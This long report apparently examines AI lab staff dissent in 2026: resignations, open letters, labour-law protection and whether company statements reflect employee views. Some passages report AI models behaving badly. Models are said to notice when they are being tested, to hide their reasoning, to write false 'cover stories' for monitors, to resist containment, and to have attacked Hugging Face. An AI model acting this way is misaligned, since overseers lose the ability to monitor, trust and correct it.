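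The terms on which assessors can talk to staff matter most to a worried employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

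These rules would have helped Korbak in one respect, because an employee on the approved list has a clearer basis for talking to an assessor. They also give OpenAI a reasonable way to protect its secrets. But an engineer who is not on the list cannot tell Apollo in confidence that a test result is misleading, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI. If an approved colleague told Apollo the same thing, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

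## Resignations and open letters by AI staff in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three researchers, but other AI staff resigned in 2026 and publicly explained why. Many more stayed and signed open letters. Their warnings reached a very large audience, although few contained facts that outsiders could check.

### What the people who left disclosed

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February. In a letter to colleagues, which he posted on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. Two weeks after he resigned, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because Sharma gave no example, nobody outside the company can tell whether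 he had that decision in mind.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay in the New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. The public already knew about the advertising decision, so readers could judge her argument without seeing a confidential document. Under the exit agreement that OpenAI dropped in 2024, a former employee could have lost her equity for publishing the same essay.

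Neither resignation is known to have changed a company's policy. *Entrepreneur* grouped them with the departures of two xAI co-founders that week, but gave no safety reason for either co-founder's exit. The number of people leaving is poor evidence of danger unless they give their reasons.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread on X, quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving AI, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The post received more than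 115 million views.

Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers, and that he routinely saw this in his work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he described executives and senior researchers who choose their words carefully for the press and are much more frightened in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. These are one participant's impressions of unnamed colleagues and are hard to prove or refute.

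He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. His thread contained no incident for a regulator to investigate and no document to request, though the press called him a whistleblower. He argued that competition makes shortcuts inevitable even at a well-meaning company, so only governments or an industry-wide slowdown can remove the pressure. Readers can assess that argument without inside information, though his experience of both companies gives it some weight.

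Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His admission is stronger evidence on this point than Coxon's statement because he is one of the people who would be responsible for such a plan.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

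Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand AI employees signed a letter about the same race. They published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

The signatories reasoned that AI developers may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to suspend their largest training runs for three months, each would want proof that the other had stopped, and neither currently has a reliable way to get it.

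The letter asked for preparations for a slowdown, but its signatories disagreed about whether they wanted one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

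The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduced a count by employer from the first evening: 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three companies' staff as listed on LinkedIn. Some Meta staff also signed, but Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, conspicuously absent.

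Many of the signatories were senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, a co-sponsor of California's SB 53, helped to organise the letter. Its website gives names, jobs and employers but does not explain how the organisers verified them. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to display his pseudonym. This suggests that someone looked at individual entries, but it does not show that anyone confirmed where every signatory worked. A false entry would be much harder to spot for a junior engineer than for a famous signatory.

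Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to its own research on self-improving AI. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress, and that the company hoped to contribute to US government-led work. Google replied with a general statement about developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment to CNN, whose report appears in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

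OpenAI may also have helped write the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported his claim slightly differently, saying that OpenAI's researchers had helped. The letter was still the work of staff if the researchers acted on their own initiative, but if the company was involved, it was partly a corporate position signed by employees.

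In an earlier letter, in February, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, and seemingly accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of both companies later backed Anthropic in a court brief, acting in a personal capacity.

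The February signatories wanted their employers to refuse an important customer, while the July signatories asked a government for something Anthropic had already called for in June. This probably explains the letters' different receptions better than the number of signatures does.

### From Coxon's thread to Amodei's essay

After Coxon resigned, staff at several developers pressed their leaders for more than the July letter had requested. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees across the companies for a report carried by The Irish Times. Six of them said some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

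On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development between companies, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November.

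Amodei offered less than the pause some staff wanted. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), an article scornful of the warnings.

The evidence that staff caused these commitments is mostly the order of events. Nobody involved is known to have said on the record that Amodei wrote the essay because employees pressed him, and he could have started it weeks earlier. He had signed the July letter, and his company had called for a coordinated way to pause in June. Altman had discussed pacing with the White House before Coxon resigned. Executives and staff were also reacting to the same events, especially the attack on Hugging Face.

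Staff pressure may well have affected when Amodei published and how urgently he wrote, but it is less likely to have given him the idea. Drafts or internal messages from before 8 September could settle this, but none are public.

The companies also had reasons to prefer a slowdown that someone else organised. According to the Times report, they feared that agreeing among themselves to pause could raise antitrust concerns, since the law limits agreements between competitors to restrict output. Both were planning stock market listings, and Chinese developers were close behind. Staff pressure can also help management, because an executive who wants the government to coordinate a slowdown can cite employees' worries as evidence that it is necessary.

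Some staff wanted an organisation that would last after news coverage faded. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who later warned others about their job security, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people still in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 how much leverage a nearly unanimous workforce has, but the Coalition's size is unclear. It is not known to have won a concession from any company.

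### The anonymous warnings of November

On 24 November, Axios published the strongest claims yet attributed to insiders. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of AI developers felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

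Readers cannot tell how widely employees share this view. Mills described her sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them worked outside the two companies. She did not report how many were employees, how many worked at each company, or how many had tested the models themselves. Even if all of them were current staff, they would be well under 1% of the workforce. People content with their employer's precautions also have less reason to talk to a reporter.

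The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since whistleblower law gives disclosures to journalists very little protection and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers less than two months before. Mills may well have known who they were and checked what they told her. But readers cannot tell whether a source had seen a test result or heard about it from a colleague, or whether the source had recently lost an argument with a manager.

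The sources alleged that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This fits Tomek Korbak's warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, though his warnings are not independent evidence if he or his former colleagues were among the sources. An outside assessor with access to the models could test the allegation, whereas whether a model is too dangerous to release is a matter of judgment on which two researchers could disagree after seeing the same results.

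In the replies that Axios published, neither company denied the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. After Anthropic's stock market listing a few days earlier, Amodei had also promised not to speed up training or deployment without enough confidence in the models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

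Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is correct, and it makes the sources' concern more serious. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never meant to release, so withholding it from release would not have prevented the attack. The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also least clear for internal tests.

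Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Employees who accepted such an invitation would take a legal risk, because SB 53 may not protect reports to members of Congress and Senator Grassley's bill had not passed.

### What labour law protects

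The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, the right to take joint action for their "mutual aid or protection". If five engineers write to management about unsafe working hours, the company may not dismiss them for it. An engineer who complains only on her own behalf usually has no such right. A dismissed employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay.

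The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees, whatever their job title. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. A research lead who decides which of four colleagues runs which experiment might therefore have no protection, even though her signature on an open letter would carry more weight than theirs.

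Legal protection also depends on the subject of the protest. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may appeal to legislators and the public over their interests as employees, but warned that the connection to those interests can become too remote. The Board applied a similar limit in Waters of Orchard Park (2004), denying protection to nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline. The nurses had acted out of concern for the residents, not over their own working conditions. Researchers who want to delay a model because it could harm strangers are in much the same position.

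Employees can also lose legal protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had distributed handbills that criticised its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute. AI staff who publicly call their company's model unsafe without connecting this to their own work could lose protection for the same reason.

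The 2024 Right to Warn letter would probably have had a stronger claim to protection than "Pacing the Frontier", because its signatories wanted contract changes and an end to retaliation, which are terms of employment. The July signatories asked for government action on a danger to everyone, though most had little to fear once their employers had endorsed the letter. The Coalition could strengthen its members' position by asking, for example, for clear rules on talking to outside assessors or a right to refuse work on tests they consider unsafe. The Board might still deny protection if it saw such a demand as only a means of stopping a product.

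In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. Under British law, an employer does not have to negotiate with a union just because staff have joined it, and it is uncertain whether Google has since recognised one for these staff. If Google refused, a union with enough support could seek compulsory recognition, but this covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could still decline to discuss military contracts or the release of a model if the union raised them.

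### Leaving or staying

Coxon's case shows how much publicity a resignation can attract. He was fairly junior and had been at Anthropic for four months, but within days of his resignation senators were calling for investigations and staff at other companies were speaking publicly. A person who leaves can also campaign full-time and can't be fired for it.

But he could no longer see the models he was warning about. At the current speed of development, his knowledge of unreleased systems will be out of date within months, and confidentiality obligations cover much of it. Someone who stays can repeat a test, argue against a launch, or tell an outside evaluator which records to ask for. Employees who stay can sometimes speak out too, as Hubinger did when he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% while working for Anthropic. The October dismissals at OpenAI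 are a reason to doubt that every employee could safely do the same, even though the company denies that criticism was the cause.

Anthropic requires six months' service before any equity vests, and Coxon left two months short of that. Had he stayed until early November, he would have owned some stock shortly before the company's record listing on the 19th. Because he gave up this equity, it is hard to argue that he was trying to profit from Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

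An upcoming stock market listing gives staff a reason to delay resigning, because leaving costs them less once they can sell their shares freely. OpenAI's staff cannot yet do that.

Speaking out can also cost employees more after a listing, because their shares trade daily and can fall on bad news. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading on the day of the Axios report, although nothing shows that the report caused the fall. An employee cannot always avoid the loss by selling before she speaks out, because selling while she knows of a serious test failure that the company has not disclosed could be insider trading.

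An employee worried about the general direction of the industry loses little influence by resigning and gains a larger audience. Someone with evidence of a particular danger will usually do better to stay long enough to report it to a legally recognised official, because she may need more documents and can still resign afterwards.

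## Whether a company's statements represent its staff

Most AI staff never resign in public or sign an open letter, so outsiders learn what they think mainly from what their employers publish. These publications are an unreliable guide because a company decides which research carries its name and who may speak for it. Google and OpenAI have both had disputes with researchers over such decisions.

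### Google and the paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and five others, four of whom worked at Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the paper's argument that training such models takes a great deal of energy, that nobody can check such large collections of text for prejudice, and that people easily mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's search engine already relied on a language model.

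Bender (2022) says in the talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* that the paper passed Google's internal approval process before the authors submitted it to a conference in October. In late November Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her complaint to colleagues that her manager could only read the objections aloud to her from a confidential document, and that Google would not tell her who wrote them.

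Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account, which Platformer also published. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper but had received this one a day before the deadline, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both accounts can be true if a colleague approved the paper for submission before the full review.

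Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. She set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. According to Dean, she said she would work out a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google treated this as a resignation and cut off her email account while she was on holiday. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Gebru said Google had fired her and that she had never offered to resign.

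Google had a legitimate interest in the quality of work that carried its name. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. A check for sensitive material should be enough if a paper expresses only its authors' views. Google can reasonably control the argument too if the paper expresses the company's view, but readers should then treat its papers as corporate statements rather than independent scholarship.

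Google tightened its control over its researchers' papers in 2020. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the company had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a version of the same story, quotes a senior manager who told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

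In February 2021 Google closed an inquiry into Gebru's departure without disclosing its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. He also called the sensitive-topics review confusing and promised a clearer process, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Bloomberg (2021) noted that he did not say whether Google's ethics researchers could criticise the technology in its own products.

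*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published the following month, states in its acknowledgements that some of its seven authors "were required by their employer to remove their names". Removing the names prevented readers from mistaking the paper for Google's position, but it also hid that three more Google researchers had helped to write it. Anyone who judged staff opinion from papers with Google's name on them would therefore have underestimated the disagreement inside the company.

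### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham's complaint was about research that OpenAI published as its own. He worked on the company's economic research team and left in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relayed a WIRED investigation. WIRED's sources said that at least one other team member had left and that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses.

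In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore went further and wrote that Cunningham had accused the team of acting like a "propaganda arm", a phrase that is Landymore's paraphrase. Cunningham's reported words are milder, describing competing pressures without accusing anyone of publishing something false.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects. But because it had put AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A manager could read this as a reason to publish a bleak finding with a proposed remedy, or to hold the finding back until a remedy exists.

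Other evidence is mixed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had left a year earlier, partly for "more freedom to publish", but he also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. OpenAI has since published research on job losses. According to Morningstar, OpenAI's economists put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, and judged reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses even among those. The finding is convenient for OpenAI but may still be correct. To test Cunningham's complaint, an outsider would need a list of the studies the team proposed and dropped, with the reasons.

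OpenAI is open about combining the two roles. *The AI jobs transition framework* describes the company's task as both sharing data and publishing policy ideas. This arrangement can produce good research, but readers cannot tell from the published work which conclusions the economists would have reached at a university. Cunningham now works at METR.

### What "we believe" can mean

The same team later explained its methods in a post, OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*. "We believe strongly that AI is transformational," it declares, over the signature of the whole Economic Research Team. A sentence like this can be true in at least three ways:

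- someone with the authority to speak for the team approved it;
- most members of the team personally think so;
- the members are committed to treating it as the team's view, whatever each of them thinks.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert developed the third reading in *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work. On her account, a group believes something when its members have openly shown that they are willing to accept it together, and all of them know this. For example, four reviewers might have to rate the danger of a new model. Two privately think it high and two think it low, but after a meeting they agree to publish "moderate". That is now the group's view, although none of the four holds it. If one reviewer then tells a journalist that the group considers the danger high, she has let the others down and they can fairly rebuke her, but she can still say that she personally disagrees.

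Critics, including the philosopher K. Brad Wray, reply that this is acceptance and not belief, because a group can adopt a position for practical reasons as well as on the evidence. If an AI developer needs to launch in March and therefore adopts the view that its safeguards are adequate, outsiders can learn little about the safeguards from that view.

Gilbert's account fits a committee better than a company with thousands of staff, most of whom never discuss a given statement before it appears. It could be extended to companies if people who take a job thereby accept that certain executives will state the company's positions. This acceptance commits an engineer at OpenAI to not claiming that the company thinks something else. It does not commit her to agreeing with the stated position, and it is not evidence of whether she does.

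### Three reviewers and a release

Even a company that asked its staff and followed the majority could publish a conclusion that most of them reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit examine this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three reviewers vote under a company rule that a model is safe to release if, and only if, its safeguards will stop outsiders from misusing it and monitoring will catch it if it misbehaves by itself.

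| | Safeguards will stop misuse | Monitoring will catch misbehaviour | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority's views contradict one another. If the company follows the majority on each of the two premises and draws the conclusion, it will announce that the model is safe, although two of its three reviewers disagree. If it has them vote only on the conclusion, it will hold the model back but be unable to give a reason that most of them accept.

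A better voting system will not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following: allow members any consistent set of views, count them equally, settle every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent result. A group that wants a coherent position must therefore sometimes override its members. The company in the example could announce "we believe the model is safe" without lying or ignoring anybody's vote, but readers would be wrong to conclude that its reviewers think so. Readers would learn much more if the company published the table.

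### What the law requires of a corporate statement

Company law does not require staff to agree with what their employer says. For a contract or other commitment, courts ask whether the speaker had authority. A company can give authority expressly or create the appearance of it, for example by giving someone the title of chief executive and letting her negotiate. An engineer who promises on X that her employer will never sell a certain model does not bind the company. Her words may still be used as evidence against it in federal court, where an opponent can generally use what an employee said about her own work.

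The leading case on statements of opinion to investors is Omnicare, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a supplier of pharmacy services to nursing homes, said when it sold shares to the public that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it does not actually hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. For example, an executive who says "we believe this is legal" without having consulted a lawyer might mislead investors by omission.

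The Court also considered internal dissent. If one junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal and six senior colleagues approve it, the company may say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. By the same reasoning, if a prospectus such as Anthropic's said the company believes its safeguards are adequate, omitting one researcher's objection would not make the statement misleading. If the whole team responsible for testing the safeguards had objected, the omission would be much harder to defend, because investors would expect the opinion to rest on that team's work.

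SB 53 applies a similar test to developers' public statements. It forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI staff, explains that the act's fines for large developers also apply to statements that violate the ban.

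Suppose a large developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If all ten of its testers believe this but none has run a relevant test, the company could be breaking the law, because their shared guess is hardly a reasonable basis for the claim. If six of the ten doubt a claim that careful tests support, the company may well be within the law. The testers' doubts are evidence of what the executives knew and whether they acted reasonably, but the number of doubters does not by itself decide whether the company broke the law.

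### Staff who speak for themselves

In March 2026 Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, joined employees of Google and OpenAI in an amicus brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which bars military contractors from using its products in their defence work, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, counted more than 30 signatories, and Telegraph India's *OpenAI and Google engineers back Anthropic lawsuit over Pentagon AI blacklist* reported nearly 40.

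Dagens' *Military use of AI sparks industry clash* reported that the employees signed in a personal capacity. Dean, who in 2020 had decided for Google which paper could carry its name, gave the court only his own opinion in 2026, so the brief did not commit Google to anything. His job title still carried some weight despite the disclaimer, and press reports of the brief gave it prominently. Microsoft filed a brief as a company, which established its position but not whether its engineers shared it.

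The OpenAI employees who signed the brief also agreed with their chief executive, Sam Altman, on the main point. Mint's *‘Unprecedented and unlawful’* quotes him as saying that enforcing the label would be "very bad for our industry and our country". They came closer to criticising their employer when they called developers' contractual limits on the use of AI "a vital safeguard", because OpenAI had reportedly accepted terms that Anthropic refused. A divided appeals court panel later let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

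Company rules usually leave room for personal opinions. Google's public code of conduct tells staff not to reveal confidential information in social media posts or give the impression that they speak for Google without authorisation, but it does not require them to agree with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic staff openly disagree with their employers on X, though neither company is known to have published a full social media policy. American labour law limits rules so broad that they would discourage employees from discussing their pay and conditions. An employee who adds "these views are my own" makes clear that she speaks for herself, but the phrase does not protect her if she reveals a secret, and in most American states it may not stop her employer from dismissing her for the opinion.

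### What a signature count can establish

ETV Bharat's *Google And OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic In Pentagon Blacklist Legal Battle* (2026) said the brief reflected "a broader mood among AI researchers", citing the open letter that Google and OpenAI staff had begun in February, which had nearly 900 signatures by then. Dagens likewise inferred that employees of different companies agreed with one another more than their leaders did. Both may be right, but the numbers do not establish it.

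Take a company with 5,000 staff, 350 of whom sign a letter. If every signature is genuine and sincere, at least 7% of the staff agree with it. The other 4,650 might all disagree, or might all agree and have stayed silent because they were busy, afraid or unaware of the letter. The number of signatures depends on two unknowns, the share of staff who agree and the share of those people who sign:

signatures = staff × share who agree × share of those who sign

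If 350 of a company's 5,000 employees sign a letter, it could be that 10% of the staff agree with it and 70% of those signed, or that 70% agree and only 10% of those signed. The number of signatures alone doesn't show whether the letter represents a determined minority or a mostly silent majority.

A growing count is equally ambiguous. The February letter went from about 200 signatures to nearly 900 by March, but the new signers may have just heard about it rather than changed their minds. The same caution applies to the 1,324 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier". A nearly complete list, such as the one OpenAI's staff produced in 2023, leaves little doubt about how many people signed, but the pressure to join in makes it harder to know what they believed.

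Signatures do show that named people were willing to take a public position, and a list that includes a chief scientist refutes any claim that only junior staff are worried. A petition can also change a company's conduct when only a small minority signs it. In 2018 nearly 4,000 Google employees, under 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial footage, and Google withdrew from the programme. Two years later about 1,600 Google employees, roughly 1% of the staff of Google's parent company, protested over Gebru's treatment. They won an apology and new procedures, but not her return.

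### Better ways to find out

An anonymous survey of all staff would come closest to measuring opinion, if most people answered. Suppose 3,000 of a company's 5,000 employees respond and 60% of them agree that its latest safety claim is accurate. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on what the other 2,000 think. If 4,500 respond and 60% agree, the true share is between 54% and 64%, so the company can truthfully say that most of its staff agree. An outside body should run the survey and should not publish results for teams so small that colleagues could identify respondents.

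Anthropic has used a staff survey for a narrower purpose. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, it reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company relied mainly on this survey to judge how far the model could automate AI research. Disclosing the number was good because it lets readers see how little the survey supports. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with about 17% of comparable staff disagreeing. The question also concerned the model's abilities, not whether staff accepted the company's wider claims about safety.

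A survey gives every answer the same weight, although a person who ran a test knows more about it than someone in sales. Published dissents would make that knowledge public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees formally decline to concur with a document they worked on, and their reasons can be published with it. Anthropic did something related in 2025 when it released a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with an internal review and an outside review by METR. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, to let staff challenge risk decisions internally. Their summary mentions no duty to publish the disagreement.

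Plaintiffs would quote a published dissent in court, as company lawyers may object, but under Omnicare a company is in a stronger position if it has disclosed a serious disagreement than if investors later discover that it left one out. The risk of revealing secrets is a better reason for caution, though an editor could usually remove the technical details and leave the conclusion. The greater difficulty is that colleagues in a small team can easily identify a dissenter, just as they can identify someone who reports anonymously, so publication would help only if the company also protected her from retaliation.

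Signed safety assessments would show who endorses a claim. Developers usually write system cards as "we", so readers can't tell whether the people who ran the tests agree with the summary. Each evaluator could sign a short statement of what she tested, what she found and whether the published conclusion follows. It is unclear whether any developer requires this. Managers could pressure evaluators to sign, and if the company left out the names of those who refused, readers would not know, just as readers of the author list on Gebru's paper could not see who was missing. The company should therefore publish how many evaluators it asked. Staff could tell whether a statement such as "Five of the seven people who tested this model endorse this conclusion" was true, and a regulator could check it.
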